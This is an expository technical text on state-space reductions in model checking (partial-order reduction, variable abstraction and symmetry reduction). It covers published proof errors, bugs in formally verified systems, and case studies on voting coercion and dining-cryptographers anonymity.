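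A second example shows a problem with requiring that strategies never get stuck. A voter selects candidate *a* or *b* on an electronic ballot machine and then presses *send*. The machine has a single local state for all three events, and a strategy without recall must pick one event per local state. Picking a vote blocks *send*, and picking *send* blocks the vote. Every joint strategy therefore gets stuck, so the voter and the machine together cannot enforce even a goal that is always true. Dropping the requirement would be worse, because a stuck strategy would then enforce every goal, including a contradiction.

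The reduction theorem was correct, so a reduced model would have produced the same wrong result as the full one. Jamroga and colleagues write that a verification framework is useful only if "the property we think we are verifying is indeed the one being verified".

### Silent steps and richer choices

Their first repair adds a silent step, a loop that changes nothing, to every state in which some combination of the agents' choices blocks all events. The silent step occurs only when the agents' current choices block every other event. The stuck run now continues forever with silent steps. The conference is open in that run, so the formula is false, as it should be.

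Silent steps also let opponents block a strategy. If the Steering Chair and the General Chair want an on-site meeting, the Organizing Chair can choose *online* and stall the system forever. Jamroga and colleagues therefore offer an optional assumption called opponent-reactiveness, which requires agents outside the coalition to make a choice that lets the run continue whenever they have one. Under this assumption, the Steering Chair and the General Chair can enforce an on-site meeting, and the Organizing Chair alone can enforce that none takes place. Both results can hold because each assumes that the other side gives way, so any report of such a result needs to state the assumption.

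The concurrency-fairness assumption from the previous section also needed a correction. In the stuck state, *on site* and *online* both remain possible in the model, so the old definition discards the stuck run as unfair and brings back the original error. The new definition applies only to events that the strategy allows.

The second repair lets an agent choose a set of events it is ready to take part in. The ballot machine then has one choice, the set of all three events, and the voter decides which of them happens. The machine can no longer force a reactive voter to vote for *a*, but the voter and the machine together can complete a vote for *a*.

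The reduction still works after both repairs, with small adjustments. The search always keeps the silent steps, and condition C3 applies only to cycles without them. This gives the same reduced model as removing the silent loops, reducing the rest as before and putting the loops back. Essentially the old argument shows that runs without silent steps have equivalent runs in the reduced model, and Jamroga and colleagues give a longer argument for runs with silent steps. The rest of the proof still holds, and the theorem's restrictions on formulas and strategies still apply.

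### A checker that overlooks a violation

The reduction in the train example comes before any check of the property. Many checkers save memory by doing both at once, which is called on-the-fly model checking. The checker runs the model alongside a small automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the property, and searches for a run that both allow. Peled's *Combining partial order reductions with on-the-fly model-checking* gives conditions for reducing the model during this search, and a version of Spin implemented them. According to the accompanying theorem, the reduced search finds a violation whenever the full model has one. Siegel showed in 2019 that the algorithm is flawed, as Neele, Valmari and Willemse (2020) recount in *A Detailed Account of The Inconsistent Labelling Problem of Stutter-Preserving Partial-Order Reduction*.

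A counterexample needs only two agents, the blinking lamp from the train example and a switch. The switch is initially off, and somebody can turn it on, after which it stays on. The property forbids any run in which the switch is off at first and then on forever. The model violates this property when somebody turns the switch on and the lamp keeps blinking.

The automaton for violations has two states. In *waiting*, it reads that the switch is off and either stays or guesses that this is the last time the switch is off. If it guesses, it moves to *final*, where it accepts only states with the switch on. The search can find the violation only if it combines the guess with turning the switch on.

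The algorithm chooses the events to explore separately for each move of the automaton:

- If the automaton stays in *waiting*, blinking leads back to the start and closes a cycle. C3 then requires the search to explore both events. Turning the switch on leads nowhere, because the automaton in *waiting* cannot continue once the switch is on.
- If the automaton moves to *final*, blinking leads to a new combined state and closes no cycle, so the search may explore blinking alone. The switch is still off there, the guess was wrong, and the automaton cannot continue.

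The search satisfies all the conditions but never combines the guess with turning the switch on. It explores an under-approximation that omits every run violating the property, so it wrongly reports that the property holds.

Spin 6.4.9 has the same fault. It finds the violation in this example with its reduction switched off but reports no error with the reduction switched on. Choosing the events according to the automaton's state before its move would make both moves from the start use the same set, but Neele and colleagues note that this repair works only for a certain class of automata. Every property that ignores repeated labels has an automaton in a suitable class, although that automaton may be larger.

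The error does not affect the theorem on strategic ability, since that reduction treats the model alone and involves no such automaton.

### The inconsistent labelling problem

An older error concerned stubborn sets, a family of partial-order reductions with more permissive conditions than those used for the trains. In 1992, Valmari published a theorem stating that the full and reduced models are stuttering equivalent. Decades later, while applying stubborn sets to a class of games, Neele could not reproduce the proof. The proof correctly showed that every run has a counterpart with the same visible events in the same order. Researchers had mistakenly thought it obvious that the two runs then also have the same labels, up to repetition.

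In everyday terms, the counterexample by Neele and colleagues can take the form of a parcel delivery. The door of a house is open and the hall is empty. There are five events, each of which can occur once:

- *close* and then *open*, by a caretaker;
- *deliver*, by which a courier puts a parcel in the hall, possible only while the door is open;
- *take back*, by which the courier leaves with an undelivered parcel, possible whether the door is open or closed;
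- *collect*, by which a resident removes the parcel and shuts the door for good, possible only after the first three events.

Let *q* be the proposition that the door is closed and the hall is empty. *Deliver* is invisible because it occurs only while the door is open, so *q* is false before and after it. *Take back* is invisible too. The stubborn-set conditions allow the search to explore only these two events at the start and postpone *close*.

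| Order of events | Does *q* hold? | In the reduced model? |
|---|---|---|
| close, open, deliver, collect | no, yes, no, no, yes | no |
| deliver, close, open, collect | no, no, no, no, yes | yes |
| take back, close, open | no, no, yes, no | yes |

The runs in the first two rows have the same visible events, but *q* becomes false and then true again only in the first. The formula G(*q* → G(*q* ∨ G ¬*q*)), which means that *q* never becomes true again after becoming false, is true in the reduced model and false in the full one. It contains no X, so by the theorem it should have the same value in both.

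The mistake is that invisibility only guarantees that an event does not change the labels in states where it can occur, and *deliver* cannot occur while the door is closed. Moving *deliver* to the front makes the hall full instead of empty when the door is closed, and the old conditions did not require these two closed-door states to have the same label.

Under the repaired condition, an invisible event that the search moves to the front must also be possible at each intermediate point of the postponed sequence. From each point, it must lead to the same state as taking the event first and then the sequence up to that point. *Deliver* fails this test, so the search can no longer postpone *close* in this way. Neele and colleagues proved the corrected theorem in full. A reviewer's comment showed them that an even weaker condition would be enough, but they kept theirs to avoid introducing new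 mistakes at the last minute.

They conclude that probably no practical tool was affected. The old condition is very hard to compute exactly, so tools use a stricter test, such as whether two events touch a common variable, and this test implies the repaired condition. The model checker LTSmin, for instance, was correct even though the published theory behind it was wrong. The reduction used for the trains was safe in theory as well, because it treats events that share an agent as dependent, and *close* and *deliver* share the door.

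Neele and colleagues also report an error more closely related to strategic ability. Bønneland and colleagues had published a reduction for games in which player 1 tries to reach a goal and player 2 tries to avoid it. The reduction kept the reachable goal states but not necessarily the runs that avoid them. In the counterexample, player 2 can avoid the goal in the full game by playing *a* and then *b*. In the reduced game, player 2 can only start with *b*, which leads to the goal, so player 1 wins. Bønneland and colleagues confirmed the error and corrected it in 2021.

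### Sixteen bugs around proved code

Some developers avoid the gap between model and program by proving the program itself correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code, tested it under faults such as lost and duplicated network packets, and found 16 bugs.

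| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 2 | 3 | 11 | 16 |

The shim layer is the thin, unproved code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can lose and duplicate packets, so a duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi deleted its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang.

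One of these flaws shows how hard it is to tell what a proof covers. When a Verdi server that had fallen behind by more than 500,000 requests tried to catch up, the leading server ran out of stack memory and crashed in a function from the proved code. The function computed the right list, but the proof did not cover how much memory the computation needed.

The bugs in tools and specifications could let faulty programs pass verification. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output too early, so it reported success if the underlying prover crashed, even for a program with a false assertion. IronFleet's specification also did not require the system to execute each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that filters out duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that their notion of correctness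 did not include this guarantee and added a comment saying so. A user who expected exactly-once execution would have relied on a property that nobody had proved.

The study also gives the best evidence in favour of verification. In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in how the three systems implemented their distributed protocols, which are hard to get right. A year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. The comparison is loose because the unverified systems were larger and had far more users to report faults. Three research prototypes are also too few to show how common such bugs are elsewhere.

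Developers who check a model instead of the code can reduce the differences between the two by modeling the changed code in more detail. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) does this for ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed programs. It combines detailed specifications of the changed modules with coarse specifications of the others, while preserving the interactions between them. The method found six severe bugs, and ZooKeeper's developers adopted the fixes.

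### What machine-checked proofs would remove

After finding an error that had stood for decades, Neele and colleagues recommended proof assistants, programs that check each step of a proof written by the user. Brunner and Lammich had already used one, Isabelle/HOL, in *Formal Verification of an Executable LTL Model Checker with Partial Order Reduction*. They first tried to formalise Peled's on-the-fly algorithm and discovered that its proof relied on an invalid lemma. The lemma fails because, as in the lamp example, copies of the same model state paired with different automaton states may be reduced differently. They spent a significant amount of time looking for another proof but found none, because the theorem itself was false, as the later counterexample showed.

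Brunner and Lammich instead verified static partial-order reduction, a simpler method that analyses the program text before the search starts and marks a set of steps that breaks every cycle. The search therefore does not need to detect cycles, and the reduction no longer depends on the property automaton's moves. They proved the theory and the implementation correct, down to the generated code, for a fragment of Spin's input language.

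A proof of this kind rules out the on-the-fly error and the inconsistent labelling problem, because each came from an invalid step in a written argument. It would not have caught the conference error, where every step followed from a definition that did not mean what its users thought. It also would not remove the bugs in the shim layer, which were outside the proved code.

Recent work extends such proofs to other reductions. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026) formalises a reduction for probabilistic models in Isabelle. *DissProve* (2026) verifies protocols by replacing concrete states with abstract ones, and its central theorem is proved in the proof assistant Lean. The proof assumes several lemmas about which concrete states an abstract state represents, and the researchers "believe" these lemmas "to be reasonable". The lemmas link the reduced model to the full one, so they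 are the first part of the proof to check. *iSMC* (2026) instead certifies a model checker's results interactively, which does not require a proof of the whole program.

Writing proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. For *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), AI agents wrote most of the proof scripts for a theorem that covers any number of processor cores. The agents could change auxiliary lemmas freely, because the proof assistant Rocq checks every step and a bad lemma cannot make a false theorem pass, but they needed approval to change the hardware design or the specification. The researchers also reviewed about 500 lines of generated definitions by hand. A proof assistant cannot do this review because a definition can be free of contradictions and still describe the wrong thing.

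## Postal voting with variables removed

Partial-order reduction leaves out redundant orders of events but keeps everything the agents store. In a voting model, each voter may store the candidate she chose, whether she signed her declaration and how she asked for her ballot, and every combination of these values produces a separate global state. Many properties do not depend on such details, so Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems*, let the user name the variables to drop, and a program rewrites the system description without them.

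The rewritten description generates an over-approximation of the full model. Jamroga and Kim designed the method so that people who know the application well but have little training in computer science can choose the variables.

### Ten states become six

Jamroga and Kim describe each agent as a graph whose nodes are locations, such as *idle* and *voted*, along with variables that each have finitely many possible values. An edge between two locations can carry a guard (a condition that must hold before the agent takes the edge), an update that changes variables, and a channel on which one agent sends and another receives in the same step. A global state consists of every agent's location and every variable's value.

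Their running example is a small version of Asynchronous Simple Voting, with one voter, one coercer and three candidates. The voter chooses a candidate, stores the choice in the variable *vt* and moves from *idle* to *voted*. She then has two options:

- She shows the coercer proof of her vote and moves to *obeyed*. In this step she copies *vt* into a shared variable *sh*, and the coercer copies *sh* into *Kvt*, which records what he knows about the vote.
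- She refuses and moves to *disobeyed*, and the coercer sets *Kref* to 1 to record the refusal.

In both cases the coercer moves from *idle* to *halt*. All variables start at 0.

If the user wants to remove *vt*, the program first estimates which values it can have at each combination of locations. It starts with the set {0} at (idle, idle) and an empty set everywhere else. The edge to *voted* can store 1, 2 or 3, so the program adds these values at (voted, idle). The next two edges don't change *vt*, so the same three values carry over. Whenever a set grows, the program rechecks the locations that follow, and it stops when no set grows.

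| Voter, coercer | Estimated values of *vt* | States, full model | States, reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle, idle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| voted, idle | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| obeyed, halt | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| disobeyed, halt | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 6 |

The program then makes one copy of each edge for every value that *vt* may have at the edge's starting location, replaces *vt* with that value, and deletes any assignment to *vt*. The edge from *voted* to *obeyed*, which copied *vt* into *sh*, becomes three edges that set *sh* to 1, 2 and 3. The copies of the edge to *disobeyed* are identical because that edge never used *vt*. The three *obeyed* states stay separate because *sh* and *Kvt* still record a candidate. With *m* candidates, the reduced model has *m* + 3 states and the full model has 3*m* + 1.

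The formula AG(¬*disobeyed* ∨ *Kref* = 1) means that the voter cannot refuse without the coercer learning of it. It is true in the six-state model and therefore in the ten-state one. The formula AG(¬*obeyed* ∨ *Kvt* = *vt*) means that the coercer learns the true vote of an obedient voter. It is also true in the full model, but to prove it, a user must keep *vt*, because that variable appears in the formula.

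The program goes through all combinations of locations without listing the global states. There are fewer combinations than global states, since each one covers every combination of values at those locations, but their number still grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Kim, 2023) describes a shortcut for systems with many copies of the same agent. It estimates the values from a single copy, as if partners were always available to send or receive. This is much faster, but the estimate may include more values that never occur, which makes the check more likely to be inconclusive.

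Jamroga and Kim's tool produces a new system description in the input format of the model checker UPPAAL. The user can open this description in UPPAAL's graphical editor and inspect what the reduction did.

### Why positive answers carry over

The proof pairs each state of the full model with the reduced state that has the same locations and the same values for all remaining variables. This pairing meets the three conditions for a simulation.

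1. Initial states are partners, because the program changes neither the initial locations nor the initial values of the remaining variables.
2. Partners have the same labels, provided that the formula mentions no dropped variable.
3. Suppose the full model takes an edge while *vt* has the value *c*. The estimate for that location includes *c*, so the reduced description has a copy of the edge with *c* in place of *vt*. The guard of this copy holds in the partner state, and its update gives the remaining variables the same values as the original does. The copy therefore leads to a partner of the next full state.

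Therefore, if an ACTL* formula mentions no dropped variable and is true in the reduced model, it is also true in the full model. The third step requires only that the estimate include every possible value. Extra values only add edges, which does not affect the proof.

For an under-approximation, the program starts with all values at every location and removes those that might not occur. By the dual theorem, an ACTL* formula that is false in the resulting model is also false in the full one. But Jamroga and Kim show that this estimate never contains more than one value at a reachable location. In the voting example, the voter may have chosen any of three candidates, so no single value is certain after the vote and the estimate is empty. The program therefore copies none of the edges that leave *voted*, so the reduced voter can do nothing after voting.

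The published paper and the preprint state both theorems in the same form, and neither accounts for states in which no event can occur. The model adds a loop from each such state to itself, so every run is infinite. Suppose a voter can post her ballot only if she has signed it, and the user removes the variable for the signature. In the full model, a voter who has not signed is stuck, so AF *posted* is false. In the reduced model, the estimate includes both signed and unsigned, so the edge to *posted* can always be taken, the state gets no loop, and AF *posted* is true.

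The under-approximation of the coercion example fails in the opposite direction. The reduced voter is stuck in *voted*, so AF(*obeyed* ∨ *disobeyed*) is false in the reduced model but true in the full model.

Formulas of the form AG *p*, where *p* is a condition on single states, are safe with both over- and under-approximation because a loop leads to no new state. For other formulas, both theorems hold if the model with fewer behaviours has no stuck states. This model is the full one for an over-approximation and the reduced one for an under-approximation.

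### From five voters to eight

Jamroga and Kim tested the method on a simplified postal election, with one election authority and a variable number of voters and candidates. Each voter declares whether she wants to receive her election package by post or collect it in person. The package contains a declaration to sign and a ballot. She returns both forms, filled in or blank, and the authority counts the vote only if she has signed the declaration and filled in the ballot. The property is a form of resistance to ballot stuffing:

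AG(Σᵢ *tally*[*i*] ≤ Σⱼ *pack_sent*[*j*] ≤ *NV*)

Here *tally*[*i*] is the number of votes counted for candidate *i*, *pack_sent*[*j*] records whether the authority has sent voter *j* a package, and *NV* is the number of voters. The formula means that there are never more counted votes than packages sent, or more packages sent than voters. It has the form AG *p*, so the problem with stuck states does not affect it. The model contains no forger or package thief, so the formula concerns only the procedure as designed.

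They compared three abstractions:

- Abstraction 1 drops each voter's memory of her vote and of whether she signed.
- Abstraction 2 drops the information about how a voter gets her package, but only at locations where it no longer matters. The voter's own record disappears once she has the package, and the authority's once it is collecting votes.
- Abstraction 3 combines the two.

UPPAAL ran on a laptop and confirmed the formula in every model that fitted into memory, so no abstraction produced a spurious counterexample. With five voters and three candidates, the full model has 5.16 million states and took 25 seconds to check. Abstraction 1 left 230,000 states, Abstraction 2 left 379,000, and Abstraction 3 left 42,100. For Abstraction 3, the program took 0.2 seconds to rewrite the model and UPPAAL then took 0.4 seconds to check it. The results for three candidates were as follows.

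| Voters | States, full model | Seconds | States, Abstraction 3 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,900 | 0.04 | 838 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 236,000 | 0.95 | 5,940 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 5,160,000 | 25 | 42,100 | 0.4 |
| 6 | out of memory | – | 297,000 | 4.7 |
| 7 | out of memory | – | 2,080,000 | 31 |
| 8 | out of memory | – | 14,400,000 | 349 |
| 9 | out of memory | – | out of memory | – |

The limit for three candidates therefore rose from five voters to eight. The article's text gives six and nine, but according to its results those are the limits for one candidate. The counts in the paper about the tool also give five and eight.

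With five voters, the reduced model is 123 times smaller, but UPPAAL can handle only two or three more voters than before because each added voter multiplies the number of states. The next table shows this growth as the number of states in the largest model that UPPAAL completed, divided by the number with one voter fewer.

| Candidates | Most voters, full model | Most voters, Abstraction 3 | Growth per voter, full model | Growth per voter, Abstraction 3 |
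|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 13.9-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 17.9-fold | 6.6-fold |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 21.9-fold | 6.9-fold |

Adding candidates barely affects how fast the reduced model grows with the number of voters, because the voters no longer store their choices and the candidates appear only in the authority's tally. The reduction saves more states as the number of voters increases. With six voters and three candidates, the full model has 113 million states, 380 times as many as the reduced one. But the reduced model still grows almost sevenfold with each added voter, and at that rate it would have about 2 × 10¹⁷ states with twenty voters. A thousand times more memory would allow about two more voters in the full model and three or four more in the reduced one.

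The rewriting also becomes slower as the number of voters grows, because it goes through all combinations of locations. For Abstraction 3 with one candidate, it took 0.25 seconds or less with up to five voters, 8 seconds with eight and 65 seconds with nine.

Jamroga and Kim also tried using under-approximations to check a false claim, that the authority has sent a package to every voter by the time it collects the votes. With five voters and three candidates, the reduced model had 11,100 states. The reduction saved no time, because UPPAAL checks the model as it builds it and found a violation in the full model within a hundredth of a second. A smaller model would help more with a checker that has to build the whole model first.

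A second benchmark, in the paper about the tool, gave similar gains. Several AI agents in a ring gather data, learn and pass their models to one another, while an attacker impersonates one of them and always passes on a model of the lowest quality. The property to be verified was that at least one agent is always compromised. Jamroga and Kim removed every variable of the learning agents except the quality of their models. With five agents, including the attacker, this cut the number of states from 21 million to about 150,000, and the limit rose from five agents to seven.

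### When too much is gone

The user might drop a variable that the property does not mention but still depends on. Suppose the voter can show her receipt to two coercers, and the property is that they never see different names. This holds in the full model because she copies both receipts from *vt*. If the user drops *vt*, the voter can choose any name on each of the two edges, so she can show candidate 1 to the first coercer and candidate 2 to the second. UPPAAL would then report a spurious counterexample.

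Counterexample-guided refinement, the cycle of checking, replaying and splitting that Clarke and colleagues automated, can restore the missing detail. Replaying the run in the full model reveals that a voter who has shown candidate 1 cannot go on to show candidate 2. The method therefore separates the states in which she chose candidate 1 from those in which she chose candidate 2. The states in which she chose candidate 3 can go into either group.

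If candidates 2 and 3 stay in the same group, the next check finds a run in which the voter shows first 2 and then 3, and the procedure has to split the group. Any two candidates in the same group allow such a run, so the property can be proved only when each candidate has its own group. With *m* candidates and one split per round, this takes *m* − 1 rounds and ends with *vt* fully restored between the vote and the second receipt.

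Refinement can also restore detail that is not needed to check the property. If the coercers only have to agree on whether the vote was for candidate 1, two groups are enough, candidate 1 and everyone else. The first spurious run may again show candidate 1 and then candidate 2, but this does not determine where the other candidates belong. If the procedure leaves them with candidate 1, the next run shows 1 and then 3, the one after that 1 and then 4, and so on. The procedure may end with *m* groups instead of two, and each round requires another check of a larger model. Jamroga and Kim write that lossless abstractions obtained by refinement are typically hard to compute or still too large, "quite often both".

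A user who understands the property can define the two groups directly, because the method can also merge variables or their values instead of deleting them. In the postal model, for example, the user can replace a voter's vote and signature with a single variable *valid*, which is true if she signed the declaration and filled in the ballot. This variable holds exactly the information the authority needs to decide whether to count the vote.

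Refinement is less informative for "some run" properties. Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026), in *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, give the example of a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The formula "some three steps lead to zero" is true in a coarse abstraction and false in a finer one. They also construct "switches", formulas whose truth value further refinement can always change. A verifier who refines until such a formula becomes true still doesn't know whether it is true in the full model.

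### Elections with deadlines

In a real election, voters have to register and vote within fixed periods. Kim and colleagues extended the method to agents with clocks. An edge can require that a clock has reached a certain value, and it can reset clocks to zero. A location can limit how long the agent stays there. Because the clocks measure continuous time, such a model has infinitely many states, which UPPAAL groups into symbolic states.

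The program ignores all clocks when it estimates the values of the dropped variables. Removing timing conditions can only add behaviours, so the estimate still includes every possible value. The program then rewrites the edges as before and leaves their timing conditions in place. Partner states also have the same clock values, so matching runs take the same time. Universal formulas with time limits, such as "on every run, the authority closes the vote within 11 time units", therefore also carry over.

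Kim and colleagues consider only runs that never get stuck and on which time keeps advancing. This avoids the problem with the missing loops, but it ignores stuck runs, as the original definitions did in the conference example. They note that a verifier can check for deadlocks separately. That check has to cover the full model, because in the signature example the full model has a stuck state before *posted* and the reduced model doesn't.

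The case study is a simplified model of voting in Estonia. Voters register to vote by post (between times 1 and 7), over the internet (6 to 9) or at a polling station (10 to 11). Each voter can then interact once with a coercer, who may punish her. Kim and colleagues checked two properties, each with a different coercer:

- Forced abstention: a voter escapes punishment only if she does not vote.
- Forced participation: a voter escapes punishment only if she does vote.

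They tried three increasingly coarse abstractions. The results below are for forced abstention with four voters and three candidates, where nobody can vote again.

| Dropped variables | Symbolic states | Memory (MiB) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79,000,000 | 7,113 | 369 |
| the authority's tally and turnout count | 79,000,000 | 7,113 | 369 |
| also each voter's way of voting | 1,300,000 | 122 | 6 |
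| also the vote and punishment records of all voters but one | 400,000 | 45 | 5 |

The first abstraction saved nothing, probably because the tally and the turnout are determined by the voters' own variables. Removing a variable does not make any two states equal if the remaining variables determine its value. Kim and colleagues recommend removing variables that are largely independent of the remaining ones and on which the property does not depend. They see no easy way to find such variables automatically. In the last abstraction, the user can remove the records of the other voters because each formula concerns only one voter. All voters follow the same template, so the result applies to each of them.

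Kim and colleagues report that removing variables raised the number of voters they could verify from three or four to six or seven, on a machine with 32 GB of memory. Without re-voting, the limit rose from four voters to six or seven, depending on the number of candidates. With re-voting, it rose from three to five or six. For forced abstention with three candidates and no re-voting, each added voter multiplied the size of the full model by nearly 80 and that of the coarsest reduced model by about 17.

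Both properties hold if voters cannot re-vote. If they can, the forced-participation property still holds, but UPPAAL found a violation of the forced-abstention property in under a second every time. In this model, re-voting therefore lets a voter take part and escape punishment from a coercer who demands that she abstain, but it does not help a voter who wants to abstain when a coercer demands that she take part.

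## The dining cryptographers and what agents know

In the coercion model, the variable *Kvt* stored what the voter had shown the coercer. An observer can also learn a secret that nobody showed him, by working out which situations fit what he has seen. Anonymity requires that observers cannot make such deductions. Checking anonymity on a reduced model can give the wrong result, even when the reduction is safe for temporal properties.

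### One dinner, three coins

In *The Dining Cryptographers Problem*, Chaum (1988) describes three cryptographers at a restaurant. Either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA) is paying the bill anonymously. The cryptographers want to find out whether the NSA is paying, but if one of them is, the other two should not learn who.

Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins he sees show the same side or different sides, but says the opposite if he is paying. The number of "different" announcements is odd if a cryptographer is paying and even if the NSA is.

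Suppose cryptographer 2 is paying. The coin between 1 and 2 shows heads, the coin between 2 and 3 tails, and the coin between 1 and 3 heads.

| Cryptographer | Coins he sees | True comparison | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads, heads | same | same |
| 2 (paying) | heads, tails | different | same |
| 3 | tails, heads | different | different |

There is one "different", so a cryptographer is paying. The rule works because turning over any coin changes two of the true comparisons, which keeps the number of true differences even. A payer's reversal then makes the number odd. (Two payers would cancel each other out, so the protocol assumes at most one.)

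Cryptographer 1 cannot see the coin between 2 and 3. If it shows tails, both true comparisons are "different", so 2, who said "same", reversed his announcement and is paying. If it shows heads, both true comparisons are "same", so 3, who said "different", reversed his and is paying. The coin is fair, so the announcements give cryptographer 1 no reason to suspect one more than the other.

### Defining knowledge

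An agent cannot distinguish two global states if its local state is the same in both. The formula K*ᵢ* φ, "agent *i* knows φ", is true in a global state if φ is true in every reachable global state that *i* cannot distinguish from it. *Abstraction in model checking multi-agent systems* (Cohen, Dam and colleagues, 2009) uses this standard definition. The local state has to contain everything the agent remembers. For a cryptographer, that is the two coins he saw, whether he is paying, and all the announcements.

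Chaum's requirement for cryptographer 1 is then

AG(*odd* ∧ ¬*paid₁* → K₁(*paid₂* ∨ *paid₃*) ∧ ¬K₁ *paid₂* ∧ ¬K₁ *paid₃*)

where *odd* means that everyone has made his announcement and the number of differences is odd. After the run above, cryptographer 1 considers exactly two states possible, one in which 2 is paying and one in which 3 is. One of the two is paying in both states, but neither of them is paying in both, so the formula after the arrow is true.

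Temporal operators depend only on the runs that continue from the current state. The knowledge operator K also depends on states on other runs, so a change elsewhere in the model can alter what an agent knows in the current state.

### False knowledge and false ignorance

Suppose a reduction deletes the state in which cryptographer 3 paid. Cryptographer 1 then considers possible only the state in which cryptographer 2 paid, so K₁ *paid₂* ("cryptographer 1 knows that cryptographer 2 paid") becomes true. In the full model this formula is false, because cryptographer 1 cannot tell which of the other two paid.

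Adding states has the opposite effect. If a user applies Jamroga and Kim's method to remove the variable for the coin between cryptographers 2 and 3, the two can use different values for that coin, just as the voter could show two coercers different candidates. When the NSA is paying, cryptographer 2 may compare as if the coin showed heads and cryptographer 3 as if it showed tails. The announcements are again "same", "same", "different", so cryptographer 1 can no longer rule out that the NSA is paying.

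| Model | Who may be paying, as far as 1 can tell | K₁(*paid₂* ∨ *paid₃*) | K₁ *paid₂* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 or 3 | true | false |
| One state deleted | 2 | true | true |
| One state added | 2, 3 or the NSA | false | false |

An over-approximation therefore preserves "knows" but not "does not know", provided that it keeps indistinguishable states indistinguishable. For a single state, an under-approximation does the reverse. The two halves of the requirement cannot simply be checked in separate models, because neither kind of approximation is enough to prove AG ¬K₁ *paid₂*. To prove the AG part, the reduced model must not omit any reachable state, and to prove the ¬K₁ part, it must not add any possibilities.

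One response is to give formulas a third truth value, "undetermined", as Enea and Dima (2007) do in *Abstractions of Multi-Agent Systems*. The alternative is a reduction that preserves knowledge in both directions.

### Merging what each agent can see

A one-way reduction is enough for requirements that contain only positive knowledge. Cohen and colleagues let the user merge local states and actions separately for each agent. A merged local state allows every action that any of its members allowed. Equal local states remain equal after merging, so no agent gains the ability to distinguish situations. Every ACTLK formula that is true in the reduced model is therefore true in the full one. ACTLK contains universal temporal formulas and K but allows negation only in front of basic facts, which excludes "does not know".

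The main example is a card game. Two players receive nine cards each from a deck of ten red and ten black cards, and in every round each plays one. Red beats black, and between cards of the same colour the higher number wins. The formula to verify means that if player B holds only red cards, she knows that she will win and that her opponent knows it too. The reduction drops the numbers on the cards and the players' memory of earlier rounds.

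The full model has about 3 × 10¹⁸ states. By Cohen and colleagues' definitions, the reduced model has at most 1,210, far fewer than the roughly 5 million they report. With *k* cards left, each hand can contain *k* + 1 different numbers of red cards, and the completed rounds allow 10 − *k* scores. Adding up (*k* + 1)²(10 − *k*) for *k* from 0 to 9 gives 1,210. Cohen and colleagues report no checking times.

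The same reduction also produces false ignorance. In the full game, if B holds only red cards, she will eventually know that she *has* won, because she remembers the rounds. This formula is false in the reduced game, where her local state after the last round is an empty hand whether she won or lost.

Merging can also remove an unlimited amount of data. In a second example, a sender repeats a value over an unreliable channel until an acknowledgement arrives. The sender should then know that the receiver knows the value. To prove this for one particular value, a verifier can merge all the others into "some other value". A check with two values therefore covers every possible set of values.

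### Interchangeable agents

The cryptographers all follow the same rules, so rotating the seats turns a run in which cryptographer 1 is paying into one in which cryptographer 2 is paying. *A symmetry reduction technique for model checking temporal-epistemic logic* (Cohen, Dam and colleagues, 2009) therefore keeps only initial states in which cryptographer 1 or the employer, who takes the place of the NSA, is paying. Under the usual definition of K, this reduction would create false knowledge, because every odd result would reveal that cryptographer 1 is paying.

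They therefore change how the checker evaluates K. Suppose 1 is paying and 3 cannot rule out a state in which 2 is paying. The reduced model lacks that state, but it contains a rotated copy in which 1 is paying. The rotation changes "1 is paying" to "3 is paying", which is false in the copy. The checker therefore finds, as it would in the full model, that 3 does not know that 1 is paying. In general, K*ᵢ* φ is true if the renamed φ is true in every remaining state that looks to *i* like the current one once the renaming is undone.

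The result transfers in both directions, for knowledge and ignorance alike, and even for formulas with X. It has two conditions:

- every renaming used must leave the system's steps and its set of initial states unchanged;
- the renamed formula must be equivalent to the original.

The property "Cryptographer 1 never knows that cryptographer 2 paid" violates the second condition because rotating the seats turns it into a statement about cryptographers 2 and 3, so the user has to state the property for all pairs. A program can find suitable renamings by comparing the agents' descriptions, without building the model.

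Cohen and colleagues added the method to the model checker MCMAS and verified anonymity for up to 14 cryptographers.

| Cryptographers | States, full model | States, reduced model | Seconds, full model | Seconds, reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15,360 | 3,072 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 33,792 | 6,144 | 12 | 3 |
| 11 | 73,728 | 12,288 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 159,744 | 24,576 | 13 | 7 |
| 13 | 344,064 | 49,152 | 35 | 16 |
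| 14 | 737,280 | 98,304 | 302 | 9 |

(Eleven cryptographers took less time than ten because the BDDs happened to be more compact.)

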